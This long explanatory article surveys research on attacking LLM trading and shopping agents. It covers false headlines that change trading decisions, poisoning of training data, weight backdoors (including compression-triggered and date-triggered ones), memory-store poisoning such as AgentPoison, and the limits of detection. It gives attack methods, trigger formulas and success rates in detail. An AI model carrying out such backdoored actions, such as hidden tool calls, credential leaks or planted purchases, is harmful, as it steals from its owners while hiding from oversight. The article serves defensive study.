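Wang and Saxena chose GPT-4o-mini, a cheap model, because news loses its trading value within minutes and ordinary customers won't pay much per decision. But that model dates from 2024, and Robinhood's customers can choose among models from OpenAI and Anthropic, so the tests on other models matter more for current products.

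In a replay of five attacks on five stocks with GPT-4o, the fake indicators and the fake agreement between sources no longer worked at all, presumably because both conflicted with the market data in the context. False facts still changed 93 percent of decisions. A model can't use market data to check, for example, whether the police arrested somebody last night.

GPT-5, which reasons at length before answering, changed 45 percent of its decisions in the same test, compared with 44 percent for GPT-4o. The false facts didn't change its decisions on the two stocks where it had no position, but they did 33 to 100 percent of the time on the other three. The fake indicators that had no effect on GPT-4o worked on GPT-5 60 percent of the time. Some of these changes may be noise, because each combination had only three runs and users can't turn down GPT-5's randomness. Still, the result suggests that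 reasoning alone doesn't solve the problem.

The test with ordinary-looking headlines covered four models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and false posts changed between 46 and 72 percent of their decisions. Wang and Saxena used the 12 posts that had worked best on their first agent, so an average post would probably do worse. But the same text worked on competing companies' models, which means an attacker doesn't need to know which model a victim uses.

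The best-known precedent is a false tweet about the White House that a group called the Syrian Electronic Army posted from the Associated Press account in April 2013. In the review, Wang and Saxena showed that tweet to the three newer models, with "Barack Obama" changed to "the President". DeepSeek's model sold in 99 percent of cases and Gemini in 96 percent. Luna almost always held, usually writing that the report needed confirmation.

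With Obama's name restored, Gemini sold in only 28 percent of cases, and most of its other replies mentioned the 2013 hack or called the report a hoax. It had apparently learned about this hoax in training, and that knowledge would not help it recognize a new one.

Luna wasn't always cautious, either. It sold every time it was shown a fake press release modeled on one from 2000 that cut the value of the technology company Emulex by $2.2 billion in 16 minutes. Luna had no way to look for confirmation, so it could only ask for it. An agent with a search tool could check for a second report, although an attacker can post the same lie in several places. The 2013 hackers also controlled a trusted news agency's account, and the benchmark's attacker doesn't have that access.

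### Groups of agents

Dividing a decision among several model calls might let one correct another's mistake. Wang and Saxena tried this on eight stocks with five attacks that changed 75 percent of a single agent's decisions. A chain of news analyst, risk evaluator and trader lowered the rate to 28 percent. The rate fell to 9 percent when three analysts reported to an aggregator that advised the trader. With a debate among three analysts, the rate was 74 percent, apparently because the discussion led them to agree on one false story.

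The aggregator did better than any other defense in the benchmark, but Wang and Saxena never gave it a true report of an arrest, so we don't know whether it would act on one. A system that ignored all startling news would score just as well, and its owner would go on holding shares in a company that was really in trouble. Without an attack, the aggregator's trader traded one stock out of eight, the same as the single agent, so it isn't completely passive, though one trade is little evidence.

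A single false item changed every decision, even among 240 invented market headlines. The agent did not check whether a report was true. Its one reliable protection was that it checked which company the report concerned, so a post about one company changed only 7 percent of decisions about another.

Voting protects an agent only under some conditions. In Na and colleagues' test with GPT-4.1, three analysts decided by majority vote. False news meant to cause a sale succeeded 0.7 percent of the time, while false news meant to cause a purchase succeeded 44 percent of the time. On many days, one of the two honest analysts already favored buying, so the attacker needed only one more vote.

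Sua, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Contagion on the Trading Floor*, also found that groups can reduce the effect of an attack. Their attacker controlled a share of the social media posts about Apple that GPT-4o-mini agents read in a replay of November 2021. When relentlessly negative posts made up 30 percent of what the agents read, the month's return fell by 5.6 percentage points for a single agent, 3.2 points for a group with one coordinator and 1.4 points for a group with two. Results from one stock in one month aren't enough to rank the three setups. The researchers also assumed that the posts would reach the agents, and supplying 30 percent of the posts about Apple would take an attacker a lot of work.

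### Attackers with more access

In *TradeTrap*, Yan, Mei and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker already inside the system who controls its news feed, tools, prompts or stored records. They replayed one October of trading in about 100 Nasdaq stocks, starting with $5,000. For an agent that chooses its own tools, fake news lowered the return from 11.6 to 5.3 percent. In a version without news, rewriting the agent's instructions lowered the return from 7.8 to 0.9 percent. False information and false instructions therefore did about the same damage here, although rewriting an agent's instructions takes far more access than planting an instruction on a web page.

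The largest loss came from false information about the agent's own account. When Yan and colleagues falsely told an agent with a fixed sequence of steps that it still held a stock, it kept selling, built up a short position while the market rose, and lost 61 percent. When they falsely told the other agent that it held none of a stock, it kept buying, and its return rose from 7.8 to 9.8 percent because the price went up. An attacker who can alter what an agent reads about its holdings may well be able to place orders directly, so these results are better evidence of how badly agents fail than of how thieves would attack them.

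*AutoRedTrader* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes software that makes small changes to real Bitcoin news, such as altering a figure or turning a rise into a fall. The software records which kinds of change affected the agent's decisions and uses those more often. This is closer to an adversarial example, because the attacker searches for what works. The altered news changed the agent's decision on 16 of 60 trading days in the spring of 2023 (26.67 percent). The best competing method changed it on 13.

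The test favored the attacker. Altered items made up 69 percent of the news that the agent retrieved, and the attack software had access to the agent's decisions and returns. The software could also add text to the agent's prompt, for example to make the agent overconfident, which is closer to an instruction than to false news. Without that text, the attack changed the agent's decisions on 14 days. Giving the agent a summary of past prices reduced the number for the full attack, which included the text, to 11 days. These differences could easily be due to chance because they involve so few days.

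### From changed decisions to money

Changing an agent's decision doesn't reliably cost its owner money. In a Bitcoin test, Liu and colleagues' attack lowered the return only slightly, from 23.5 to 22.3 percent, and the three competing attacks raised it to between 40 and 53 percent. In Na and colleagues' test, the typical successful attack did not change the final value of a $100,000 portfolio, whether it used false news or false instructions.

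Wang and Saxena followed six stocks for two months, starting with $10,000 and the ability to borrow another $10,000. A single false post left the owner slightly better off on average. Repeated false good news left accounts $1,309 ahead, mostly because one stock rose sharply, and repeated false bad news left them $309 behind. An owner who looked only at the balance might never suspect an attack.

The attacker therefore has to profit from the orders that the agents place. Each false item of good news led the agent to buy about $16,000 of stock, or 80 percent of its $20,000 in buying power. For 1,000 identical agents, that would be

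$$1{,}000 \times 20{,}000 \times 0.8 = 16{,}000{,}000 \text{ dollars}$$

This assumes that all of them follow the stock, see the post and act on it, and that their accounts are much larger than most customers have. At Robinhood's average account size of around $1,700, and without borrowing, 1,000 agents would move about $1.4 million. Even $16 million would matter mainly in a thinly traded stock.

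Wang and Saxena estimate that someone who trades ahead of the agents would make roughly $10 per agent, or $10,000 from 1,000 agents. If the profit shrank in proportion to account size, the attacker would make less than a dollar from Robinhood's average customer. The post costs almost nothing, but the attacker needs capital and a brokerage account, and the trades leave a record. The man behind the Emulex hoax had sold the stock short, and the FBI arrested him within a week.

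### What a live test would have to measure

All of these experiments use past or simulated markets, and in most of them the researchers put the false item directly into the agent's input. Lu and Zhang came closer to real conditions by adding their articles to a collection of 17.4 million, and the forecasting system's own search retrieved 84 percent of the articles they added. But they wrote each article for a question they already knew.

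A live test would first have to measure how often a stranger's post reaches an agent. Researchers could do this harmlessly by posting true but trivial statements about a company, each containing an unusual phrase, and looking for those phrases in the logs of customers who had agreed to take part.

The next experiment would use practice accounts and a private copy of the news feed, because publishing false news about a real company would be market manipulation. The agents should run current models with the tools that customers' agents have, including web search. Each agent would see a false report meant to prompt a trade, an instruction to make that trade, a neutral item and a true report of a similar event, all presented as ordinary headlines. The true report is as important as the false one, because a defense that makes an agent ignore both is useless to someone who trades on news. For each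 item, the researchers would record whether an order was filled, whether it was to buy or sell, its size and how quickly it was filled.

They would also need to test many customers' agents on the same item at the same moment to find out how often the agents all sell together. Practice orders don't move prices, so the last step would be to compare the combined order with the real offers to buy and sell at that minute, estimate how far the price would have moved, and subtract the attacker's trading costs. Brokers already hold most of the records needed for this.

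## Whether an outsider can plant a trigger in the model's weights

A false headline affects an agent's decisions only if the model treats it as true. A backdoor in the weights is difficult for an attacker to plant, but it does not have this limit, because training has already taught the model how to respond to the trigger. The sentence containing the trigger can be true and include no instructions, so it would get past both a defense against instructions from untrusted sources and a check for a second source.

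### Training on two kinds of example

Suppose a trading firm fine-tunes a model on examples that pair a headline with a sensible order, and an attacker slips in some examples of their own. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AutoBackdoor*, describe the training that follows as minimizing a single loss over both kinds of example. Written out, it has two parts:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\ell\big(f_\theta(x),\,y\big)\;+\sum_{(\tilde{x},y^{*})\in P}\ell\big(f_\theta(\tilde{x}),\,y^{*}\big)$$

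Here $\theta$ is the model's weights and $f_\theta(x)$ is its answer to the input $x$. $D$ is the clean set, with correct answers $y$. $P$ is the attacker's set, in which every input $\tilde{x}$ contains the trigger and every answer is the attacker's chosen action $y^{*}$. The loss $\ell$ is large when the model's answer differs from the one in the example. Minimizing both sums trains the model to answer clean inputs correctly and to take the attacker's action when the trigger is present. Both sums can be small at once in a large network because they cover different inputs.

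Suppose an attacker plants a trigger involving Corvane Tin, a fictional mining company. The clean training examples pair thousands of headlines about many companies, including Corvane, with reasonable decisions. The attacker's examples all contain the phrase "steady lamps at Corvane" and have the same answer, which is to buy as much as the account allows. Months later, the attacker buys Corvane shares, gets the phrase into a press release, and sells the shares to the agents that react. A person reading the release would see no reason for the agents' orders.

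A developer who tests the model on clean headlines measures only the first sum. If the phrase appears in one ordinary headline in a million, a test on 10,000 headlines has a 99 percent chance of not including it.

### From stop signs to shopping agents

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes a customer who pays an attacker to train a network. The customer keeps back some labeled data and accepts the network only if it is accurate enough on that data, so the attacker has to pass this test and still control what the network does when the trigger appears. Two networks could do this together if one did the customer's task, the other looked only for the trigger, and a final layer let the second overrule the first. The attacker can't add a second network because the customer has specified the design, but can train one network to do both jobs by mixing examples that contain the trigger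 with ordinary ones.

In their traffic-sign test, planting the backdoor lowered accuracy on unmarked signs by less than 1 percent. They then retrained the network on clean data, as a customer might, to read Swedish signs instead of American ones. The trigger still lowered the new network's accuracy by 25 percent on average.

An attacker can put a trigger in more places in an agent than in a classifier. In *Watch Out for Your Agents! Investigating Backdoor Threats to LLM-Based Agents*, Yang, Bi and colleagues (2024) tested three arrangements on agents built from Llama 2, a 7-billion-parameter open model. In one, the trigger was in the customer's request, and the agent searched only for Adidas when somebody asked for sneakers. In another, the trigger was in the search results, and the agent searched normally but bought Adidas whenever the brand appeared. With 50 poisoned examples, the first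 attack worked 100 percent of the time and the second 78 percent. With five, the figures were 37 and 17 percent, though an unpoisoned agent already bought Adidas 9 percent of the time when it appeared in the results.

The third arrangement changed only the intermediate steps. When asked for a translation, the agent always used one particular translation service, and the customer still got a correct translation. A shopping agent altered in the same way would buy the right item at the right price but send the card details through the attacker's payment service, so an owner who checked only what arrived would find nothing wrong.

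Customers type the word "sneakers" themselves, so this attacker never has to deliver the trigger. But a common trigger also leaves more evidence. In the second arrangement, the score for how well purchases matched the customers' requirements fell from 64 to 40, which a shop or a careful customer might notice. The phrase about Corvane would leave almost no evidence until the attacker used it.

In *BadAgent*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2024) trained shopping agents to buy a particular product whenever it appeared on a page. The trigger worked at least 94 percent of the time, and the agents never made the purchase without it. However, half of the fine-tuning examples contained the trigger, and no outsider could arrange that by contributing a few documents. In their scenario, the attacker trains the model and then persuades people to download it.

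### Who can reach the weights

| Route | Who could use it | Whose agents it could affect |
|---|---|---|
| Public web text | Anyone whose pages or comments end up in training data | Anyone using a model trained on the open web, including closed models |
| Fine-tuning data | Contractors, and people who sell or publish datasets | Customers of the firm that trains on the data |
| A downloaded model or adapter | Anyone with an account on a model-sharing site | People who install it |
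| Inside access | Employees of the developer or trading firm, or intruders | Everyone who uses that model |

An adapter is a small file of extra weights that changes how a larger model behaves. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds commercial training services to data, weights and adapters as a fourth kind of access to fine-tuning. These services train a model on whatever a customer uploads. Someone who poisons a model this way harms only their own copy, unless they sell an agent built on it.

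Robinhood's customers use closed models, so an attacker can't reach them with a poisoned download. The attacker would have to poison the web data or fine-tuning data that the models' developers use, or get help from an insider there. A hobbyist who runs a crypto wallet with an open model is easier to reach. The attacker controls that model's whole training process and then only has to upload it to a sharing site with an attractive description, much as other criminals distribute infected programs.

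The number of fine-tuning examples an attacker must poison depends on the behavior they want. In AutoBackdoor, a language-model agent invents a natural-sounding trigger, writes the poisoned examples and starts the training. With 10 poisoned examples, the trigger made three open models recommend a chosen brand between 31 and 61 percent of the time, and with 200 it did so at least 94 percent of the time. *SilentCall* (2026) describes a harder goal, which is to make an agent place an extra, hidden tool call and never mention it in its reply. Across 161 training runs, no backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples. Above that number, the trigger could work at least 99.6 percent of the time. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, the agent also began making the hidden call on ordinary requests.

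One of SilentCall's triggers was the date. According to *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026), the agent behaves correctly until the system clock reaches a chosen year, then sends out login credentials alongside its legitimate tool calls. A buyer could test such an agent for months before that year and see no sign of the backdoor.

These numbers may not carry over to other models. In the fine-tuning survey's own tests, success did not rise steadily with model size, and one attack that earlier work reported as nearly perfect on larger models failed completely on models with 1 to 4 billion parameters.

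An attacker who uses public web text needs no access to a company. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, point to comment sections, which let someone place text on many websites without owning any of them. Because developers filter the text they collect, they also built a method for estimating how much planted text survives crawling and filtering. They conclude that comments are a possible way to poison pretraining data.

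### Poisoning a corpus of 100 billion tokens

Hu and colleagues tested what happens after an attacker's text gets into the training data. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text and turned each into an agent that writes computer commands. The clean training that followed had three stages: examples of good answers, preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results. The trigger was meant to make the agent download and run a script from the attacker's website. The attacker could change that script at any time, so they didn't have to decide years ahead what to steal.

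In the main experiments, poison made up 0.1 percent of the corpus, or 100 million tokens, spread over about 500,000 short documents written by Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic charged $15 per million tokens for that model's output, so generating the documents would cost an attacker about $1,500. Getting them onto the web and past a developer's filters would be much harder.

The team compared two triggers. One was a string of ten unusual punctuation marks, which an attacker would have to place where the agent reads it. The other was any file path containing a certain company's name, which would occur naturally on that company's computers. The best-known success rates are 92.7 percent for the path and 10.5 percent for the string. A prompt counted as a success if the agent wrote the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries. The appendix gives the rates for a single try.

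| Trigger | Parameters | At least once in 32 tries | Single try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary file path | 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% |
| Ordinary file path | 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% |
| Ordinary file path | 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% |
| Rare string | 0.6 billion | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| Rare string | 4 billion | 10.5% | 1.8% |

Each figure is an average of three training runs, which sometimes differed a lot. With the file path and the middle-sized model, the 32-try rate ranged from 24 to 84 percent across the three runs.

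The relevant column depends on how often the agent encounters the trigger. A path on the owner's computer appears repeatedly, so the 32-try rate is reasonable. Each agent may make only one decision based on a headline, in which case the single-try rate is the right one.

The gap between the columns also shows that repetition helps the attacker less than it seems to. In one of the runs with the rare string, the command appeared in 3.96 percent of single tries. If the tries had been independent, with the same chance on every prompt, the 32-try rate would have been

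$$1-(1-0.0396)^{32}\approx 73\%$$

The actual rate was 20 percent. The trigger never worked on four prompts in five, and it worked about one time in five on the rest. An attacker would do better to look for situations where the trigger can work than to keep repeating it where it can't.

The tasks used to test the triggers may also explain much of the difference between them. Hu and colleagues tested the file path in requests to set up computer systems, where downloading and running a script is natural. They tested the rare string in unrelated tasks and deliberately excluded anything involving downloads or installation. Their checks without a trigger used only those unrelated tasks and a standard set of command-line requests, so it is unclear how often a poisoned model would run the attacker's script on a setup request with a different path. Unpoisoned models never ran it on any prompt.

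This is not reassuring about trading agents, because buying and selling are their normal actions. A planted rule to buy Corvane would fit a trading task as well as the download fitted a setup request.

Documents that stated the rule in prose worked far better than documents that imitated a conversation in which an agent followed it. With the file path and the largest model, prose succeeded on 92.7 percent of prompts in 32 tries, compared with 3.2 percent for imitated conversations. Hu and colleagues suggest that a model learns the prose as a fact about the world, so later training does not correct it. A filter that looks for suspicious conversations would miss the prose documents, which are more dangerous.

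### How little poison is enough

Hu and colleagues also reduced the poison, using the rare string and the 4-billion-parameter model.

| Share of corpus | Poisoned tokens | Documents | At least once in 32 tries | Single try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100 million | About 500,000 | 20.0% | 3.96% |
| 0.01% | 10 million | 50,000 | 0.8% | 0.04% |
| 0.0005% | 500,000 | 2,500 | 1.4% | 0.07% |

Each row is a single training run, so the rise in the last row is probably noise. At a rate of 0.07 percent, the agent wrote the command about 22 times in 32,000 tries with the trigger, and it never did so on the same tasks without the trigger. That rate is too low for most thieves to rely on.

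A better-known result seems to contradict this. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, planted a backdoor with 250 documents. They trained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and 250 documents worked at every size, although the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The attack failed with 100 documents. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training tokens.

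Souly and colleagues' documents were longer, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens, nearly as much text as Hu and colleagues' 2,500. The main difference is that Souly and colleagues' trigger only had to make the model produce gibberish, which doesn't require choosing a tool, formatting a command or remembering a web address. They also tested it straight after pretraining, so the backdoor didn't have to survive any later training. Hu and colleagues' attack never succeeded in five tests with 250 of their own, shorter documents.

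A backdoor that makes an agent produce gibberish could still cost a trader money. The parser rejects the gibberish and no order goes out, so a trigger in the news could keep agents from selling while a price falls. But nobody has shown that such a backdoor would survive the training that turns a raw model into a trading agent. In a related test, Souly and colleagues found that further pretraining on clean data slowly weakened a trigger that made a model switch to German.

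The difficulty of the attack depends heavily on whether the attacker needs a fixed number of documents or a fixed share of the corpus. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens in 2024. If the attacker needs a fixed share, 0.1 percent of that corpus is 15 billion tokens, 150 times as much as Hu and colleagues planted. If the attacker needs a fixed number, the 100 million tokens they planted would still be enough, and the larger model might learn the rule more easily.

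For simple behaviors, Souly and colleagues' evidence favors the view that a trigger's success depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training data. For actions, the evidence is too thin to tell. With 50,000 poisoned documents and the rare string as the trigger, the 32-try success rates were 0.6, 20.8 and 0.8 percent for the small, medium and large models, in one run each and on corpora of different sizes. Hu and colleagues also did not test the ordinary file path, their stronger trigger, on the largest model with any amount between 250 and 500,000 poisoned documents, a range that contains every amount an outsider could plausibly place.

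### What later training removes

Fine-tuning on clean data, as a firm might do with an open model it suspects, did little to remove backdoors in most of these experiments. Hu and colleagues' file-path trigger succeeded on 92.0 percent of prompts after the first stage of clean training and 92.7 percent after the last. Wang and colleagues reported that their shopping backdoor survived clean fine-tuning, and the standard defenses that Li and colleagues tried against AutoBackdoor often left success rates above 60 percent.

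A more aggressive treatment works better. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba. The triggers included place names, languages and a formal writing style, and the hidden actions included transferring money and changing a bank password. The defender, who knows neither the triggers nor the actions, adds a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to behave normally when that trigger appears. This is meant to remove the unknown backdoor along with the known one.

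Across 115 experiments, adding the defender's second backdoor alone erased about 56 percent of the original backdoors. In other cases, the original trigger survived but set off the defender's action instead of the attacker's. Unlearning the second backdoor then removed nearly all of what remained. In 35 of 40 tests, the original trigger worked less than 5 percent of the time afterward.

An attacker could respond by planting several backdoors. When Huang and colleagues planted two to four together, the first step erased only about 36 percent of them. Even when the defender knew one of the triggers and removed it directly, in 8 of 60 tests of the other backdoors, the backdoor still worked at least 5 percent of the time. The team also examined the internal layers of a model that had once transferred money when it saw a certain range of internet addresses. After treatment, the model did its normal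 task, but those layers still contained traces of the old trigger.

Such traces may matter if training continues. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026) reports that harmless later training can strengthen a weak backdoor, so a model that passes a test today might fail it after an update. Huang and colleagues' method has been tested only on backdoors planted by fine-tuning in one 8-billion-parameter model, never on a rule that a large model picked up from the web.

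### Backdoors that a test of the parts would miss

People who run a model on their own computer usually compress it first. Quantization, the common method, rounds each weight to one of a short list of values. If only multiples of 0.1 were allowed, weights of 0.26 and 0.34 would both become 0.3. Two models that behave differently can therefore become identical once compressed.

In *AgentQ*, Liu and Yan (2026) publish a model with a hidden backdoor that appears only when someone compresses the model by rounding its weights. They first train the backdoor into the model and note the value each weight will round to. Then they train the uncompressed model to behave well again, keeping each weight within the range that rounds to the same value.

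The trigger never worked on six open models of up to 9 billion parameters before they were compressed. After compression, it worked 76 to 100 percent of the time under whichever of three common compression formats suited the attack best. In a mock bank test, the trigger made the compressed agent copy a confidential value that a tool had just returned into an outgoing scheduled payment. This happened in all 20 tries with each confidential value, and never without the trigger or before compression.

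The attack depends on predicting how each weight will round when the model is compressed. It failed completely against GPTQ, a method that adjusts each weight's rounding to fit its neighbors, but worked 87 percent of the time against another popular method, AWQ. An owner can guard against the attack by testing the compressed model that will handle the money, but a test without the trigger would still find nothing.

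Training data can also seem harmless when tested alone but plant a trigger when mixed with other data. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) used a model that answered only in German to write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The lists contained no German, and a copy of the model trained on them alone never answered Michael in German. Another copy, trained on the same lists plus 100,000 ordinary number lists written for other users, answered Michael in German 72 percent of the time and everyone else in English.

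Every example in the first set involved both a list of numbers and the name, so training had no way to tell which one went with German, and mostly settled on the lists. The ordinary examples showed lists without the German influence, which left the name. Clarke and colleagues express this in a simple model, where $L$ is the share of the hidden behavior that appears when the trigger does:

$$L=\frac{1}{1+c/n_p+c/(a+q\,n_c)}$$

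Here $n_p$ is the number of poisoned examples, $n_c$ the number of clean ones, and $q$ how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants $a$ and $c$ measure how hard it is to train the model to link the behavior to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With $a=50$ and $c=1{,}500$, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give $L\approx 0.03$, and adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises it to about 0.76. Clarke and colleagues picked these constants for illustration, so the match with the experiment doesn't test the formula, but the formula shows why unrelated clean data ($q=0$) has no effect. In the experiment, the model produced no German when general instruction data replaced the ordinary lists.

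A trading firm might buy 5,000 headline-and-order examples, train a trial model on them and find nothing wrong. If it then mixed them with 100,000 similar examples of its own and trained on the result, the backdoor could appear. The firm would have to test the model trained on the full mixture to catch it. Clarke and colleagues studied only small models and fine-tuning, so it is an open question whether clean web text could also bring out a backdoor from poisoned examples in a pretraining corpus.

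### Searching for an unknown trigger

A defender who knows the trigger can confirm a backdoor in minutes. If the defender doesn't know the trigger, the choice of detection method depends mostly on whether they have the model's weights.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) announced a scanner for open models. According to The Hacker News (2026), it gets the model to reproduce text it has memorized, picks out unusual fragments, and ranks them by how strongly they produce the internal patterns typical of a trigger. It can't examine proprietary models, and it relies on the model reproducing something close to the trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) found that this can be rare. Only one of 512 texts that a backdoored model wrote freely was related to the backdoor.

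Other methods examine the model's weights. The test in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) flagged every backdoored model it was tried on. At first it also flagged two clean models, only because their developers had trained them at a slower rate, but a correction removed those false alarms. The test needs clean models from a similar training process for comparison, and someone who downloads a stranger's model may not have them. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes a scanner that needs no such comparison, but it rated clean models "suspicious". In Liu and Yan's compressed-model attack, the weight statistics they checked matched the clean model's to three or four significant figures.

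Some methods can detect triggers without access to the model's weights. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) tested feeding a model's answers back to it as new prompts. This found a trigger in 2.16 percent of rounds, compared with 0.83 percent for repeating the same prompt. If every model behaved like the average, 200 rounds of the better method would find a trigger 99 percent of the time. But in one of the six models, neither method found a trigger.

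Reading transcripts helps little unless the reader knows what to look for. In the reinforcement-learning study, the hidden behavior was an unauthorized tool call that looked like normal work. A standard safety filter flagged 13 of 409 transcripts, none of them for that call. A language model acting as auditor flagged 22, one of them correctly.

Monitoring the agent at each step looks more promising. An agent operating a screen normally chooses its action because of the owner's instruction and bases it on the relevant part of the screen. When a trigger takes over, one of those two connections breaks, and *IDEA* (2026) uses this to detect attacks. Its detector caught every type of attack in its tests without being given the triggers, but it needs the model's weights and a set of clean examples. An older detector that Yang and colleagues tried on their sneaker backdoors missed at least 82 percent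 of the poisoned cases, even when it was told which step to check.

*Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, a benchmark of such methods, similarly reports that some can detect that a model is poisoned, but none reliably finds the backdoor. Detection may be enough for a buyer, who can easily reject a suspicious model, but an investigator who wants to explain a theft needs to find the backdoor itself.

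### Tracing a theft to a trigger

The publicized thefts from agents point to causes other than backdoors in the weights. Planted text set off the Grok transfer, and AIXBT's maintainers blamed an intruder in the control panel. Researchers planted the backdoors in all of these studies, and Liu and Yan say they are not accusing any public model. The lack of a publicized case is only weak evidence that nobody has tried, because an owner who saw one inexplicable purchase would probably assume the model had made an ordinary mistake.

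To tell the difference, an investigator would need the exact version of the model, its compression setting and everything in the context when it acted. The first test is to replay the decision many times, with the suspected phrase and with a harmless one in its place. If a trigger works 1.8 percent of the time, the investigator needs about 165 replays for a 95 percent chance of seeing it work at least once. The rest of the context should stay unchanged, because Hu and colleagues' rare string worked only on certain prompts.

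The investigator should then give the same context to a version of the model from before the suspected training. A convincing lie or a prompt injection would probably fool that version too, but a planted trigger should have no effect on it. If the phrase is a trigger, it should also cause the same action in unrelated contexts. The clearest sign would be the agent using a detail it could not have read. For example, if it pays a thief's account whose number appears nowhere in its context or memory, the number almost certainly came from the weights.

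Even then, the phrase could be an optimized string that exploits a natural weakness of the model. To show that somebody planted it, the investigator would have to find training documents that link the phrase to the action, and ideally retrain a small model with and without them. An owner can do the replays, but the rest of the audit requires the training data and earlier versions of the model. For a closed model, only the developer has these, if it kept them. An attacker can also plant some triggers without any training, by writing them into an agent's stored notes.

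## Triggers planted in an agent's memory and documents

To plant a trigger in an agent's stored notes, an attacker needs the agent's software to save a piece of text and retrieve it at a moment that helps the attack. Whether the software retrieves the text depends on how it searches the notes.

### How an agent finds a stored note

The search uses an encoder, a small model that converts a text into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. Developers train the encoder so that texts on similar subjects get similar vectors. The software encodes every stored entry in advance. When a request $q$ arrives, it encodes the request too, and scores each entry $k$ by the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

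$$\operatorname{sim}(q,k)=\frac{E(q)\cdot E(k)}{\lVert E(q)\rVert\,\lVert E(k)\rVert}$$

A score of 1 means that the vectors point the same way, and a score near 0 means that the texts have little in common. Suppose each vector had only two numbers, one for how much a text concerns payments and one for how much it concerns company news. A request to pay a supplier might be (0.9, 0.1), a note with the supplier's bank details (0.8, 0.2), and a note about a company's earnings (0.1, 0.9). Compared with the request, the bank details score 0.99 and the earnings note scores 0.22. The software adds the text of the highest-scoring entries, often 5 to 20 of them, to the model's context.

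The score measures what an entry is about, not who wrote it or whether it is true. A thief's note that a supplier has changed banks would score about as high as the supplier's real bank details. The model receives both as records of its owner's statements or its own past actions, so there is less reason to suspect the false note than if it had appeared on a web page.

A note that a thief plants in an agent's memory does nothing while the owner asks about earnings. The agent retrieves it when somebody asks to pay a supplier, perhaps months later, so the subject of the request acts as a trigger. The note works like a backdoor, but anyone who reads the agent's notes can find it, unlike a trigger in the model's weights.

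### A trigger computed for the search

An attacker may want an entry to come back only on a signal. Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentPoison*, developed a way to compute a short phrase for this. The attacker adds a few entries to the store, each pairing a request that contains the phrase with a harmful action. Any later request with the phrase should then retrieve those entries and no others. The program looks for the phrase $t$ that minimizes

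$$-\operatorname{mean}_{j,n}\lVert E(q_j\oplus t)-c_n\rVert\;+\;\lambda\,\operatorname{mean}_{j}\lVert E(q_j\oplus t)-\bar{E}(t)\rVert$$

Here $q_j\oplus t$ is a sample request with the phrase inserted, the $c_n$ are the centers of the clusters that ordinary entries form, and $\bar{E}(t)$ is the average vector of all the requests with the phrase. The first term moves those requests away from everything the store normally contains, the second moves them closer together whatever their topic, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. The attacker's entries contain the same phrase, so they land in the same otherwise empty region and become the requests' nearest neighbors. The program replaces one word fragment at a time and favors phrases that read fairly naturally and make the model take the harmful action.

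Chen and colleagues tested this on agents for driving, answering questions and managing health records. They planted 2 to 20 entries in stores of 700 to 23,000. In 81.2 percent of tests, everything the agent retrieved came from the attacker, and in 62.6 percent of tests the harmful outcome followed. The paper's summary gives an attack success rate above 80 percent, which fits only the retrieval figure.

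Even the 62.6 percent figure may overstate the attack's effect. One version of the health-record agent retrieved the planted entries every time and then took the attacker's intended action in 21.5 percent of cases, yet 65.6 percent of its tests were counted as ending in harm. That agent handled only 38 percent of ordinary requests correctly, so some of the harmful outcomes may have been its usual mistakes.

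This attacker needs a lot of access. They must be able to write to the store, and Chen and colleagues also gave them access to the victim's encoder. However, the trigger phrases also worked on a closed OpenAI encoder. The phrase must appear in a request too, and an owner who types "pay the electricity bill" won't include it. A trading agent that searches its notes using the day's headlines would be an easier target, because the attacker could get the phrase into a press release.

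### Planting an entry by conversation

*MemPoison* (2026) criticizes AgentPoison for assuming that attackers can write to someone else's database, which most can't. It describes an attacker who only chats with the agent and lets it save notes. Many agents save only what looks worth remembering, so this attacker still optimizes the text so that the agent will save it.

*When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) objects that an attacker would need the owner's login to chat with somebody's agent, so it considers text that arrives through the agent's tools instead. It adds that an earlier attack of that kind, Zombie Agents, needed the agent to save the same text hundreds of times. Software that discards duplicates would stop that attack.

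The objection about logins doesn't apply to agents that talk to the public. ElizaOS is an open-source framework for agents that trade crypto, post on social media and send payments. It saves conversations from every platform in one database, and reloads recent messages from all users whenever the agent answers anyone. *AI Agents in Cryptoland* (Patlan, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) showed how a stranger could use this shared history to redirect a payment. The peer-reviewed version, *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories* (Patlan and colleagues, Financial Cryptography 2026), adds a benchmark.

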